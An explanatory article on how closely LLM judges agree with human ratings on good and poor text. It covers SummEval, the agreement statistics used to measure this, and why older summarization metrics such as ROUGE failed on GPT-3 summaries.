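# How well LLM judges agree with human ratings on high-quality and low-quality text

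## LLM judges, human ratings and levels of text quality

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in response to instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM instructed to grade text. It receives a piece of writing, usually with its source material, and returns a score, a label or a preference. Researchers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, check summaries and select training data, mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, report that evaluating 100 summaries takes an LLM about two minutes and people about ten hours. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that the share using an LLM judge rose from less than 1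 percent before 2023 to 46 percent by 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent.

To justify replacing human raters with an LLM judge, researchers have both grade the same texts and report how closely the grades match, usually as a single number that combines good and bad writing. Shen and colleagues found that the match weakened as the summarization systems got better, while later studies found judges failing to notice poor outputs. Both findings can be true of the same judge, even though one suggests trouble with good text and the other with bad, because "agreement" covers several different tasks.

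### One summary, three ways to grade it

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of news summaries with human ratings, includes a program's summary of an article about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist recorded him. The summary begins with the tourist and continues "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to fall. Later it reads "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover".

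Shen and colleagues used three formats to ask ChatGPT questions such as how faithful a summary is to its article. In the reason-then-score format, the model writes a one-sentence reason and then a score from 1 to 5. For the palace summary, it might write that the wrong person falls over and give a 2. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks one of five lettered descriptions, which are scored from 1 (totally inconsistent) to 5 (fully consistent). For the palace summary, it might pick C, which is worth a 3 and describes a summary with some information that matches the article and some that does not. In the head-to-head format, the model sees two summaries of the same article and answers that one is more consistent or that they are equal. The palace summary should lose to a competent account of the guard's fall.

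Shen and colleagues ran each head-to-head comparison twice, once with the summaries in each order, because the order can change the verdict. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) swapped the order of two very similar answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases.

When ChatGPT gave its reasons before scoring, its grades were well below the human ones, while its multiple-choice grades were higher and mostly closer to them. Shen and colleagues traced some of the harshness to the written reasons, where the model would take off consistency points for repetition or fluency points for a missing detail. Head-to-head comparison requires many more calls to the model. Scoring the output of 12 systems on 100 articles takes 1,200 calls per dimension, but comparing every pair of systems in both orders takes 13,200, so Shen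 and colleagues compared only 11 of the 66 pairs. Zheng and colleagues warned, however, that separate scores may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would show. They also tried adding a correct solution to the prompt. On a small set of math questions, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials without the solution and in 3 of 20 with it.

### Where the human ratings come from

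People grade text in similar ways. They may score it on a scale, as the SummEval raters did from 1 to 5, or state a preference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put the same question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better reply. Zheng and colleagues collected about 30,000 of these votes in a month.

A more laborious method is to mark errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators highlight each mistake in a translated segment and label its type and severity. A minor error counted as 1 point, a major one as 5, a minor punctuation error as 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyze as 25. Three translators marked every segment, and its score was the average of their totals.

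Human ratings depend heavily on who gives them. For the palace summary, three experts gave an average of 2.0 for consistency and five crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) gave 3.4. For a faithful, well-written summary of the same story, the experts gave 5.0 and the crowd workers 3.8. The gap between the two summaries was therefore 3.0 points for the experts but only 0.4 for the crowd workers. Over the whole dataset, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average scores. Experts and crowd workers also disagree about translations. In a study by Freitag and colleagues, crowd workers rated one Chinese-to-English machine system above both human translations, while professionals who marked errors placed it seventh of ten, behind both. Freitag and colleagues thought that quick ratings by inexperienced people can give a useful signal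 when translations are poor, but that noise in the ratings may hide the signal as quality rises. If so, this noise could partly explain weaker agreement between LLM judges and people on good text.

Researchers average several raters' scores to reduce this noise, because individual quirks such as strictness, tiredness or a fondness for short sentences partly cancel out. In *PainterBench (2026)*, which collected ratings of how creative drawings are, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.39 and the average of eight raters reached 0.84. Reliability here means the correlation expected with a second panel of the same size. The formula linking these two figures gives about 0.66 for three raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five raters is common and recommends that makers of evaluation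 datasets seriously consider using more.

Averaging also hides real disagreement between raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people had rated each message from 0 to 4, and their scores differed by two points or more on nearly half of the messages. An average score of 2 can mean that all six found a message mediocre, or that three liked it and three did not. In the second case, a judge that gives a score other than 2 may still agree with half the panel.

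### The SummEval dataset

Much of the evidence on LLM judges and text quality comes from SummEval. To build it, Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, collected summaries of each from 16 systems, and had three experts and five crowd workers rate every summary. Shen and colleagues used the experts' ratings for the 12 abstractive systems, which write summaries in their own words instead of copying sentences from the article. This gave them 1,200 summaries, each with four scores.

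| Dimension | What the raters scored | Lowest system average | Highest system average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build into an organized whole | 2.28 | 4.18 |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | 3.27 | 4.96 |
| Fluency | Whether each sentence is grammatical and readable | 3.65 | 4.93 |
| Relevance | Whether the summary keeps what is important and leaves out the rest | 3.15 | 4.26 |

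The averages in the right-hand columns don't show how close some of the systems' scores are. On consistency, nine of the 12 systems score between 4.65 and 4.96, so most of the summaries have nearly full marks and there is little difference to rank. The best systems, BART, Pegasus and T5, date from 2019, so "high quality" in SummEval means high by the standards of that year.

The expert scores are also not fully independent. After the first round, the experts' agreement coefficient was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then reviewed the summaries on which any two of them differed by more than two points, while seeing one another's scores, and the coefficient rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this could pull scores toward the first-round average, though they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The 0.71 therefore overstates how closely three people agree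 when they work alone.

LLM judges usually do a different task from the human raters. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that people rated the summaries in groups of five, side by side, while studies of judges present one or two at a time. Some of those studies also change the scale to 1–3 or 1–100, or rewrite the definition of fluency. These differences, as well as any weakness of the model, may cause a poor match with the human scores.

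### What agreement at a quality level can mean

A text's quality level is how good it is according to human ratings. Asking whether an LLM judge agrees with people equally well at every quality level means asking at least three questions.

- **Ranking within a group.** Among good texts only, or bad texts only, does the judge put them in the order that people do?
- **Choosing between near-equals.** Given two texts with a small quality gap, meaning a small difference in human ratings, does the judge prefer the one that people prefer?
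- **Accepting or rejecting.** Does the judge pass the texts that people find acceptable and fail the ones they do not?

In a hypothetical example of how far the answers can differ, an LLM judge scores six summaries from 1 to 5. Both the judge and the human raters count a score of 3 or more as acceptable.

| Summary | Average human score | Judge's score | Acceptable to people | Accepted by the judge |
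|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | No | No |
| B | 1.7 | 3 | No | Yes |
| C | 2.3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| D | 4.0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 4.3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 4.7 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

Over all six summaries, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human averages is very high, at 0.96. The judge ranks the bad summaries in the same order as the human raters, but it doesn't separate the good ones, giving D, E and F all a 5. Anyone who looks only at ranking within each group will conclude that the judge works on bad text and fails on good text.

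Acceptance decisions give the opposite result. The judge passes all three good summaries, and it also passes two of the three bad ones because it scores bad text in the right order but too high. When comparing the good summaries in pairs, the judge may do better than its identical scores of 5 suggest. Suppose it prefers F to D and F to E, as people do, and disagrees with them only on D and E. It can then detect some differences among good summaries that its scores do not show.

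Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were better or all were worse, which doesn't help someone choose among the four. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have achieved. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 60 percent of cases when it graded them separately, but called a tie in only 4 percent when it compared them directly. The reference scores came with the data and were not new human ratings, so the study is better evidence that scoring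 answers across prompts differs from choosing among answers to one prompt than of how well GPT-5 agrees with people.

### Judges checked on weak text and used on strong text

Text-generating systems keep improving, and a judge often stays in use after the systems it was checked on have been replaced. *RealMath-Eval (2026)* describes LLM judging as established especially where strong models compare or score the output of weaker ones. If agreement with human ratings changes with text quality, high agreement on last year's systems may not hold for this year's. Many teams have no agreement figure of their own. Of the 679 papers using an LLM judge in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 254 explicitly compared it with human judgments.

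Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained to grade are less accurate on answers from stronger models than those they were trained on. They sorted answer-writing models into a weak group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of hard math problems, and a strong group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. They then trained judges to tell right answers from wrong ones using only the weak group's answers. On those math problems, every judge was less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's. Retraining the judges on strong answers improved accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

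Much of this loss in accuracy seems to come from a mismatch between the text a judge learned from and the text it grades. Judges trained on strong answers mostly lost accuracy on weak ones too, though by less, so it is doubtful that the result shows good text is harder to judge. The experiment used answers that were either right or wrong and involved no human ratings, so it bears only indirectly on summaries and essays. A judge that is only prompted has no grading examples that could become outdated in this way. But someone still chose its prompt and pass mark by looking at a particular batch of outputs, which may have been much worse than the ones it grades now.

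## Statistics for measuring agreement

Suppose human raters and two LLM judges score five summaries from 1 to 5. The harsh judge always scores one point below the humans. The uneven judge matches the humans on three summaries, scores one a point too high, and scores one a point too low.

| Summary | Human score | Harsh judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
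| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Which judge agrees better with people depends on the statistic. The harsh judge has the higher rank correlation with human ratings because it puts the summaries in exactly the right order, but it never gives the same score as people. The uneven judge usually does, so its rate of exact agreement is higher, even though it sometimes gets the order wrong.

### Correlation

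Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the human score for text $i$, $m_i$ is the judge's score, and the bars mark averages. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. The formula uses only each score's difference from its rater's average, so subtracting a point from all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. The harsh judge therefore has a correlation of 1 even though none of its scores match the human scores. The uneven judge has a correlation of 0.85.

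Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Tied texts share the average of their ranks, so the two summaries with a human score of 5 both have rank 4.5. The uneven judge has a $\rho$ of 0.76. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so a text that is slightly worse than its neighbor counts the same as one that is much worse.

Kendall's tau-b works on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the human raters and the judge prefer the same text, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. With $C$ concordant pairs, $D$ discordant pairs, $T_h$ pairs tied only in the human scores and $T_m$ pairs tied only in the judge's scores,

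$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

Five summaries make ten pairs. The uneven judge orders seven correctly and reverses one (summaries 3 and 5). Of the remaining two pairs, one is tied only in the judge's scores and the other only in the human ratings. The judge's tau-b is therefore 6/9, or 0.67. A reversed pair lowers tau-b by the same amount whether the two texts are nearly equal or are the best and the worst. A single extreme text affects tau-b less than it affects Pearson's correlation. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one far-off point to a set of invented scores, which raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99 but Kendall's only to 0.82.

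### Ties and pairwise accuracy

Pairs that both sides tie appear nowhere in the tau-b formula, so a judge gets no credit for recognizing that two texts are equally good. This matters more as text improves. In the English-to-German translations that Deutsch and colleagues examined, 53 percent of pairs had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They proposed pairwise accuracy with ties, which is the share of all pairs that the judge either orders correctly or correctly calls equal:

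$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

$T_{hm}$ counts the pairs that both sides tie. The uneven judge scores 7 out of 10.

LLM judges often give two texts the same score, while automatic metrics that produce long decimals almost never do. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied 70 percent of the English-to-German pairs, and Metric-X, a trained translation metric, tied 0.7 percent. To compare such programs fairly, Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which they set for each program to maximize its accuracy. GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 programs on tau-b, sixth on this calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth on an older variant of Kendall's statistic that counted a program's ties as errors.

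A program can get a fairly high pairwise accuracy without doing anything useful. One that called every pair a tie would have scored 0.534, compared with 0.605 for the best program. The threshold for calling a tie may also need to be reset when text quality changes. Thresholds did not carry over well between the 2021 and 2022 Chinese-to-English data, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because tied human scores rose from 23 to 41 percent.

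### Matching the scores themselves

Raw agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from both sides. It is 0 for the harsh judge and 60 percent for the uneven one. Some of those matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad p_e=\sum_k p_{hk}\,p_{mk}$$

$p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the humans and the judge each kept their usual mix of scores but assigned them at random. $p_{hk}$ and $p_{mk}$ are the shares of texts to which the humans and the judge, respectively, give score $k$. In the example, the humans and the uneven judge each give one 2, one 3, one 4 and two 5s. Chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.28, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.44. Ordinary kappa penalizes a 4 in place of a 5 as much as a 1 in place of a 5, while weighted versions give partial credit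 for near misses.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it allows any number of raters, missing ratings and different definitions of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same text, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of text. For numerical scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The uneven judge has an alpha of 0.87 and the harsh judge 0.72. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses alpha to measure how well LLM judges agree with people and with their own scores over repeated runs.

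The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in scores into differences between texts, differences in strictness between raters, and whatever is left over. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the form that measures absolute agreement for a single rater:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{V_{\text{text}}-V_{\text{rest}}}{V_{\text{text}}+(k-1)\,V_{\text{rest}}+k\,(V_{\text{rater}}-V_{\text{rest}})/n}$$

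$V_{\text{text}}$, $V_{\text{rater}}$ and $V_{\text{rest}}$ are the mean squares (the standard measure of variation in an analysis of variance) for texts, raters and the remainder, $n$ is the number of texts, and $k$ is the number of raters. For the harsh judge, the mean squares are 3.4, 2.5 and 0, which gives an absolute ICC of 3.4/4.4, or 0.77. The consistency ICC leaves out the strictness term and gives the harsh judge 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC above the absolute ICC reveals a systematic bias.

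| Statistic | Harsh judge | Uneven judge | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.85 | Constant strictness; use of a wider or narrower range of scores |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.76 | Constant strictness; distances between scores |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.67 | Constant strictness; distances; pairs that both sides tie |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | 1.00 | 0.70 | Constant strictness; distances; luck |
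| Raw agreement | 0.00 | 0.60 | Luck; how large the misses are |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.44 | How large the misses are |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.72 | 0.87 | Whether strictness or inconsistency caused the misses |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.77 | 0.88 | Whether strictness or inconsistency caused the misses |

The harsh judge is the better choice for ranking summaries. But if the goal is to accept every summary that scores at least 4, the uneven judge makes no mistakes, while the harsh judge rejects one that people accept. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics for this reason. It uses correlations to check whether its LLM judge orders answers as people do, the average error in points to check whether the judge is too strict, and kappa to measure agreement on passing or failing.

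### Which scores to compare

Evaluation datasets usually contain texts that several systems wrote from the same set of sources, such as news articles. Let $h_{ij}$ and $m_{ij}$ be the human and judge scores for the text that system $i$ wrote from source $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ sources. Researchers can calculate any of the correlations above in four ways.

| Level | Calculation | What a high value means |
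|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $\text{Corr}$ over all $N \times M$ pairs $(h_{ij}, m_{ij})$ | Judge and human scores rise and fall together over the whole dataset |
| Per-source | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{Corr}_i(h_{ij}, m_{ij})$ | Given one article, the judge picks out the better summaries |
| Per-system | $\text{Corr}_j(h_{ij}, m_{ij})$ for one system $i$, often averaged over systems | Given one system, the judge picks out its better summaries |
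| System-level | $\text{Corr}_i(\bar h_i, \bar m_i)$, using each system's average scores | The judge picks out the better systems |

Papers use similar names for different correlations. Deutsch and colleagues use "group-by-item" for the per-source correlation, while Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use "item level" for the average per-system correlation.

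The four levels can give completely contradictory results. In the next example, three systems summarize three articles, and each cell gives the human score followed by the judge's score.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Y | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Z | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

On every article, the judge and the human raters rank Z above Y and Y above X, so the per-source and system-level correlations are both 1. Within each system, though, the judge reverses the human ranking of the articles. For example, it gives all three systems their lowest scores on article 3, where people give them their highest. Each per-system correlation is −1, and the pooled correlation, which mixes the two patterns, is 0.

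In real data, the differences between these correlations are smaller but still large. Gao and colleagues collected human ratings from six datasets covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. Averaged over these ratings, GPT-4 Turbo's system-level correlation was 0.92 or 0.93, depending on its scale and settings. Its pooled correlation was 0.51 to 0.58, and its average per-system correlation was only 0.31 to 0.39. Averaging a system's scores over many texts cancels much of their random error, so a judge can compare systems well but still be poor at identifying which of one system's texts are good. ROUGE-1, an automatic metric that counts words shared with a reference text, had a system-level correlation of 0.53 and a per-system correlation of −0.02.

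A weakness of system-level correlations is that they rest on few data points. SummEval has 16 systems, and some of the other datasets have five. Gao and colleagues repeatedly split each dataset's sources in half and checked whether 32 metrics and LLM judges ranked in the same order on both halves. The average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 when the rankings were based on pooled Pearson correlations and 0.49 when they were based on system-level Spearman correlations.

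Gao and colleagues concluded that pooled Pearson performed best, but a stable ranking can still be misleading. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested a program that predicts a translation's score from the original sentence alone. Its pooled correlation with human scores was 0.26, higher than the 0.20 of BERTScore, an established automatic metric that does use the translation. The program apparently detects which sentences are hard to translate, and translations of hard sentences tend to be worse. Its per-source correlation is 0, as it should be, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score.

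Per-source correlations are also fragile, because each one uses only as many texts as there are systems, usually fewer than 30. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that error determines the correlation. DiIanni and Deutsch instead calculate one Pearson correlation over the score differences between translations of the same sentence, pooled across all sentences. A trivial error is then small compared with the serious errors in other sentences.

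### When most scores are at the top

Suppose that human raters and an LLM judge both give 95 of 100 texts a 5 and the other five a 4, but they agree on only one of the 4s.

| | Judge gives 5 | Judge gives 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans give 5** | 91 | 4 |
| **Humans give 4** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose an LLM judge and a human rate the same 100 texts, each gives 95 texts a 5 and the other five a 4, and they disagree on eight. Raw agreement is 92 percent. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Pearson's correlation is also about 0.16. If each had given half the texts a 5 and half a 4, and they still disagreed on eight, raw agreement would still be 92 percent, but kappa and Pearson's correlation would both be 0.84.

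When one answer is very common, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a medical statistics paper, it tends to appear once one of two possible answers makes up more than 60 percent of the total. The paper recommends AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and would be 0.91 in the example.

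But the low kappa is informative here. The judge found only one of the five texts that people marked down. A second judge that gave every text a 5 would find none of them, yet it would score higher than the first on raw agreement (95 versus 92 percent), AC1 (0.95 versus 0.91) and pairwise accuracy (0.90 versus 0.85). Its kappa would be 0, and its Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations would be undefined because constant scores make the denominator zero.

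Undefined correlations can distort published averages. Researchers usually drop any source sentence for which the correlation is undefined, so a metric that gives many ties is tested on fewer sentences. Deutsch and colleagues found that MaTESe, a metric that counts translation errors, had an average tau-b of 0.281, compared with 0.270 for Metric-X. But MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher average, 0.296.

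The order in which a judge sees two answers can also create a prevalence problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,981 answer pairs, each with a known preferred answer. The standard loading program always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct verdict never varies and kappa is 0 for any judge, however accurate. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

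SummEval's human scores are bunched like this on some dimensions but not others. Two thirds of summary pairs have the same human score for consistency, compared with a tenth for coherence. A narrow spread of quality generally lowers correlations (an effect called range restriction), but the shape of the spread matters too. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), seven judges had Pearson correlations with human scores of 0.55 to 0.75 on consistency and only 0.40 to 0.54 on relevance, where human scores are much less bunched. This is probably because inconsistent summaries are rare but score far below the rest, so the Pearson correlation depends heavily on how well a judge finds them. In the example of 100 texts, by contrast, the marked-down texts were only one point worse.

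### Does the choice of statistic change the verdict?

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) argue that correlation alone is not enough to approve a judge. Three experts and 54 LLMs each scored 1,994 answers for correctness (0, 0.5 or 1) by comparing them with reference answers. In the first step, 36 of the LLMs reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. In the second, Han and colleagues calculated each LLM's kappa with the individual experts and compared it with the experts' kappas with one another, which averaged 0.80. They approved 27 LLMs, of which 23 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed among themselves, and four agreed more closely.

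To show why the second step is necessary, Han and colleagues describe an imaginary judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 54 real judges resembled it. The 27 approved LLMs are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation cutoff from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same ones without the second step. The two statistics differed more among weak judges, two of which had correlations of 0.67 but kappas of 0.53 and 0.62. Having only three possible scores and a reference answer probably leaves little room for a judge to be consistently strict, so the study doesn't show that correlation is a safe substitute for kappa on a 5-point scale for fluency or relevance. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* includes SummEval's 5-point ratings, and it too reports broadly similar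 patterns for Pearson, kappa and alpha.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely, partly because researchers calculate them on different cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa in the study by Norman and colleagues, had raw agreement of 85 percent and a kappa of 0.51 on 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But correcting 85 percent for that much chance agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them.

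The grading scale also affects agreement. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could give fractional scores, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could score. The ICC between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

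The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, and it doesn't hold on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | What raters scored | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Average gap on 0–5, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | Moral judgments | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
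| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |

With 25 items per benchmark, the order of the scales within any one row is uncertain. The differences between benchmarks are much larger, but the overall figure of 0.853 hides them, along with disagreement among the LLMs. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the six LLMs' average score was 0.94 across all items but 0.57 on SummEval, where the human panel reached 0.93.

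MT-Bench has the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale but also the smallest average gap between human and LLM scores (last column), at less than half a point. The ICC measures disagreement relative to how much the texts' scores vary, so it can be low even with a small gap if the texts have similar scores. The LLMs were far worse at grading summaries and chatbot answers than at grading sentence similarity when measured by the ICC, but no worse when measured by the average gap in points.

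## How older metrics failed on better summaries and LLM judges replaced them

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly compared summarization systems with automatic metrics based on shared words, such as ROUGE. They knew that small differences in ROUGE meant little, but took a gap of 5 points or more as good evidence that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found larger gaps that pointed the wrong way. (Other papers often date this study to 2023, after a revision.)

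### GPT-3 and the older metrics

Goyal and colleagues compared three systems. BRIO, a leading model trained specifically to summarize news, had one version for CNN and Daily Mail articles and another for BBC articles. T0 was trained on many language tasks, including news summarization. GPT-3 received only an article and an instruction to summarize it, in three sentences for CNN and one for the BBC.

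The 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles dated from March to June 2022, so they were unlikely to be in the systems' training data. For each article, three crowd workers picked the best and worst of the three summaries, with ties allowed. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave them no definition of quality and asked what they would like to see while browsing the web.

Goyal and colleagues tested the metrics on 500 older articles from each of several standard collections, which come with reference summaries. ROUGE-L, in the last column below, measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference.

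| Source | System | Chosen best (% of articles) | Chosen worst (% of articles) | ROUGE-L on older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 24.7 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36 | 24 | 31.4 |
| CNN | T0 | 8 | 67 | 28.5 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57 | 15 | 20.6 |
| BBC | T0 | 30 | 29 | 35.8 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20 | 56 | 41.0 |

On CNN articles, GPT-3 scored about 7 points below BRIO and even below the figures that earlier studies had reported for copying an article's first three sentences. On BBC articles, the ROUGE-L ranking is the exact reverse of the human ranking. BRIO also scored higher than GPT-3 on BERTScore and the other reference-based metrics in both collections. One weakness of the design is that the crowd workers did not rate the same summaries that the metrics were computed on, but Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries of the older articles.

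These metrics failed largely because of the references they used. For CNN articles, the references are the bullet points that accompany each article on the website. For BBC articles, the reference is the opening sentence, which was removed from the article and treated as its summary. BRIO learned to imitate such texts, so its summaries share many words with them. Its summary of an article on mortgage rates opens with the exact rate and the week it applied to. GPT-3's summary describes how rates have dipped but remain well above last year's, and mentions that the Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates. A reader may well prefer GPT-3's summary, but it will probably share fewer words with bullet points full of figures.

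The scores on a fourth collection, Newsroom, support this explanation. Newsroom was the only one of the four that T0 had not seen in training, and the only one on which GPT-3 had a higher ROUGE-L than T0.

Metrics that need no reference did only somewhat better. Goyal and colleagues tried seven that compare a summary directly with its article, two for overall quality and five for factual consistency. On CNN articles, none ranked the three systems in the same order as people did. Several gave GPT-3 the lowest score for consistency, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in its summaries. Some of these metrics were trained to recognize good summaries using the same reference summaries. Others had been useful only for catching the typical mistakes of older systems, because their designers had tested them only on those mistakes.

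The metrics also tended to give lower scores to summaries that copied less of the article's wording. About 16 percent of the words in GPT-3's CNN summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 12 percent for BRIO. In the BBC summaries, the figures were 16 percent for GPT-3 and 25 percent for BRIO, and most of the seven metrics did match the human ranking. They may have matched it because GPT-3 copied more, rather than because its summaries were better.

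The human preference for GPT-3 was clear overall but weak on individual articles. The three crowd workers unanimously chose its summary as best for fewer than 30 percent of articles, and at least one of them chose BRIO's for more than 60 percent of CNN articles. GPT-3's summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but length explains little of the preference, since the correlation between extra length and extra votes was only 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. Goyal and colleagues concluded that readers want different things from a summary, and that the choice between two strong systems is inherently ambiguous. When the three readers of an article disagree, no judge can agree closely with all of them.

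Goyal and colleagues showed that older metrics failed on a better kind of summary, but they did not test LLM judges, so their study provides no direct evidence about whether those fail too. Even for the older metrics, the study does not separate quality from style. People preferred GPT-3's summaries to BRIO's, but the summaries also differed in style, and a metric that gives higher scores to one collection's style would have scored GPT-3's lower at any quality level.

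### The first LLM judges

A prompted LLM can grade a summary without a reference or training on one collection's style. In the first half of 2023, several groups tested whether prompted LLMs could replace human raters.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave four LLMs and three certified English teachers the same instructions for rating 400 stories from 1 to 5. People on an online writing forum wrote half of the stories, and GPT-2, an early and much weaker language model, wrote the other half from the same prompts. The teachers gave the human stories higher average ratings on all four qualities they scored. So did the two strongest LLMs, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 (a later relative of the GPT-3 model that Goyal and colleagues tested). The other two LLMs showed no clear preference.

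Telling human stories from GPT-2 stories is easier than ranking the stories within each group. For each group separately, Chiang and Lee used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings from the teachers' average ratings agreed with those from text-davinci-003's. This was a small early test of agreement at two quality levels.

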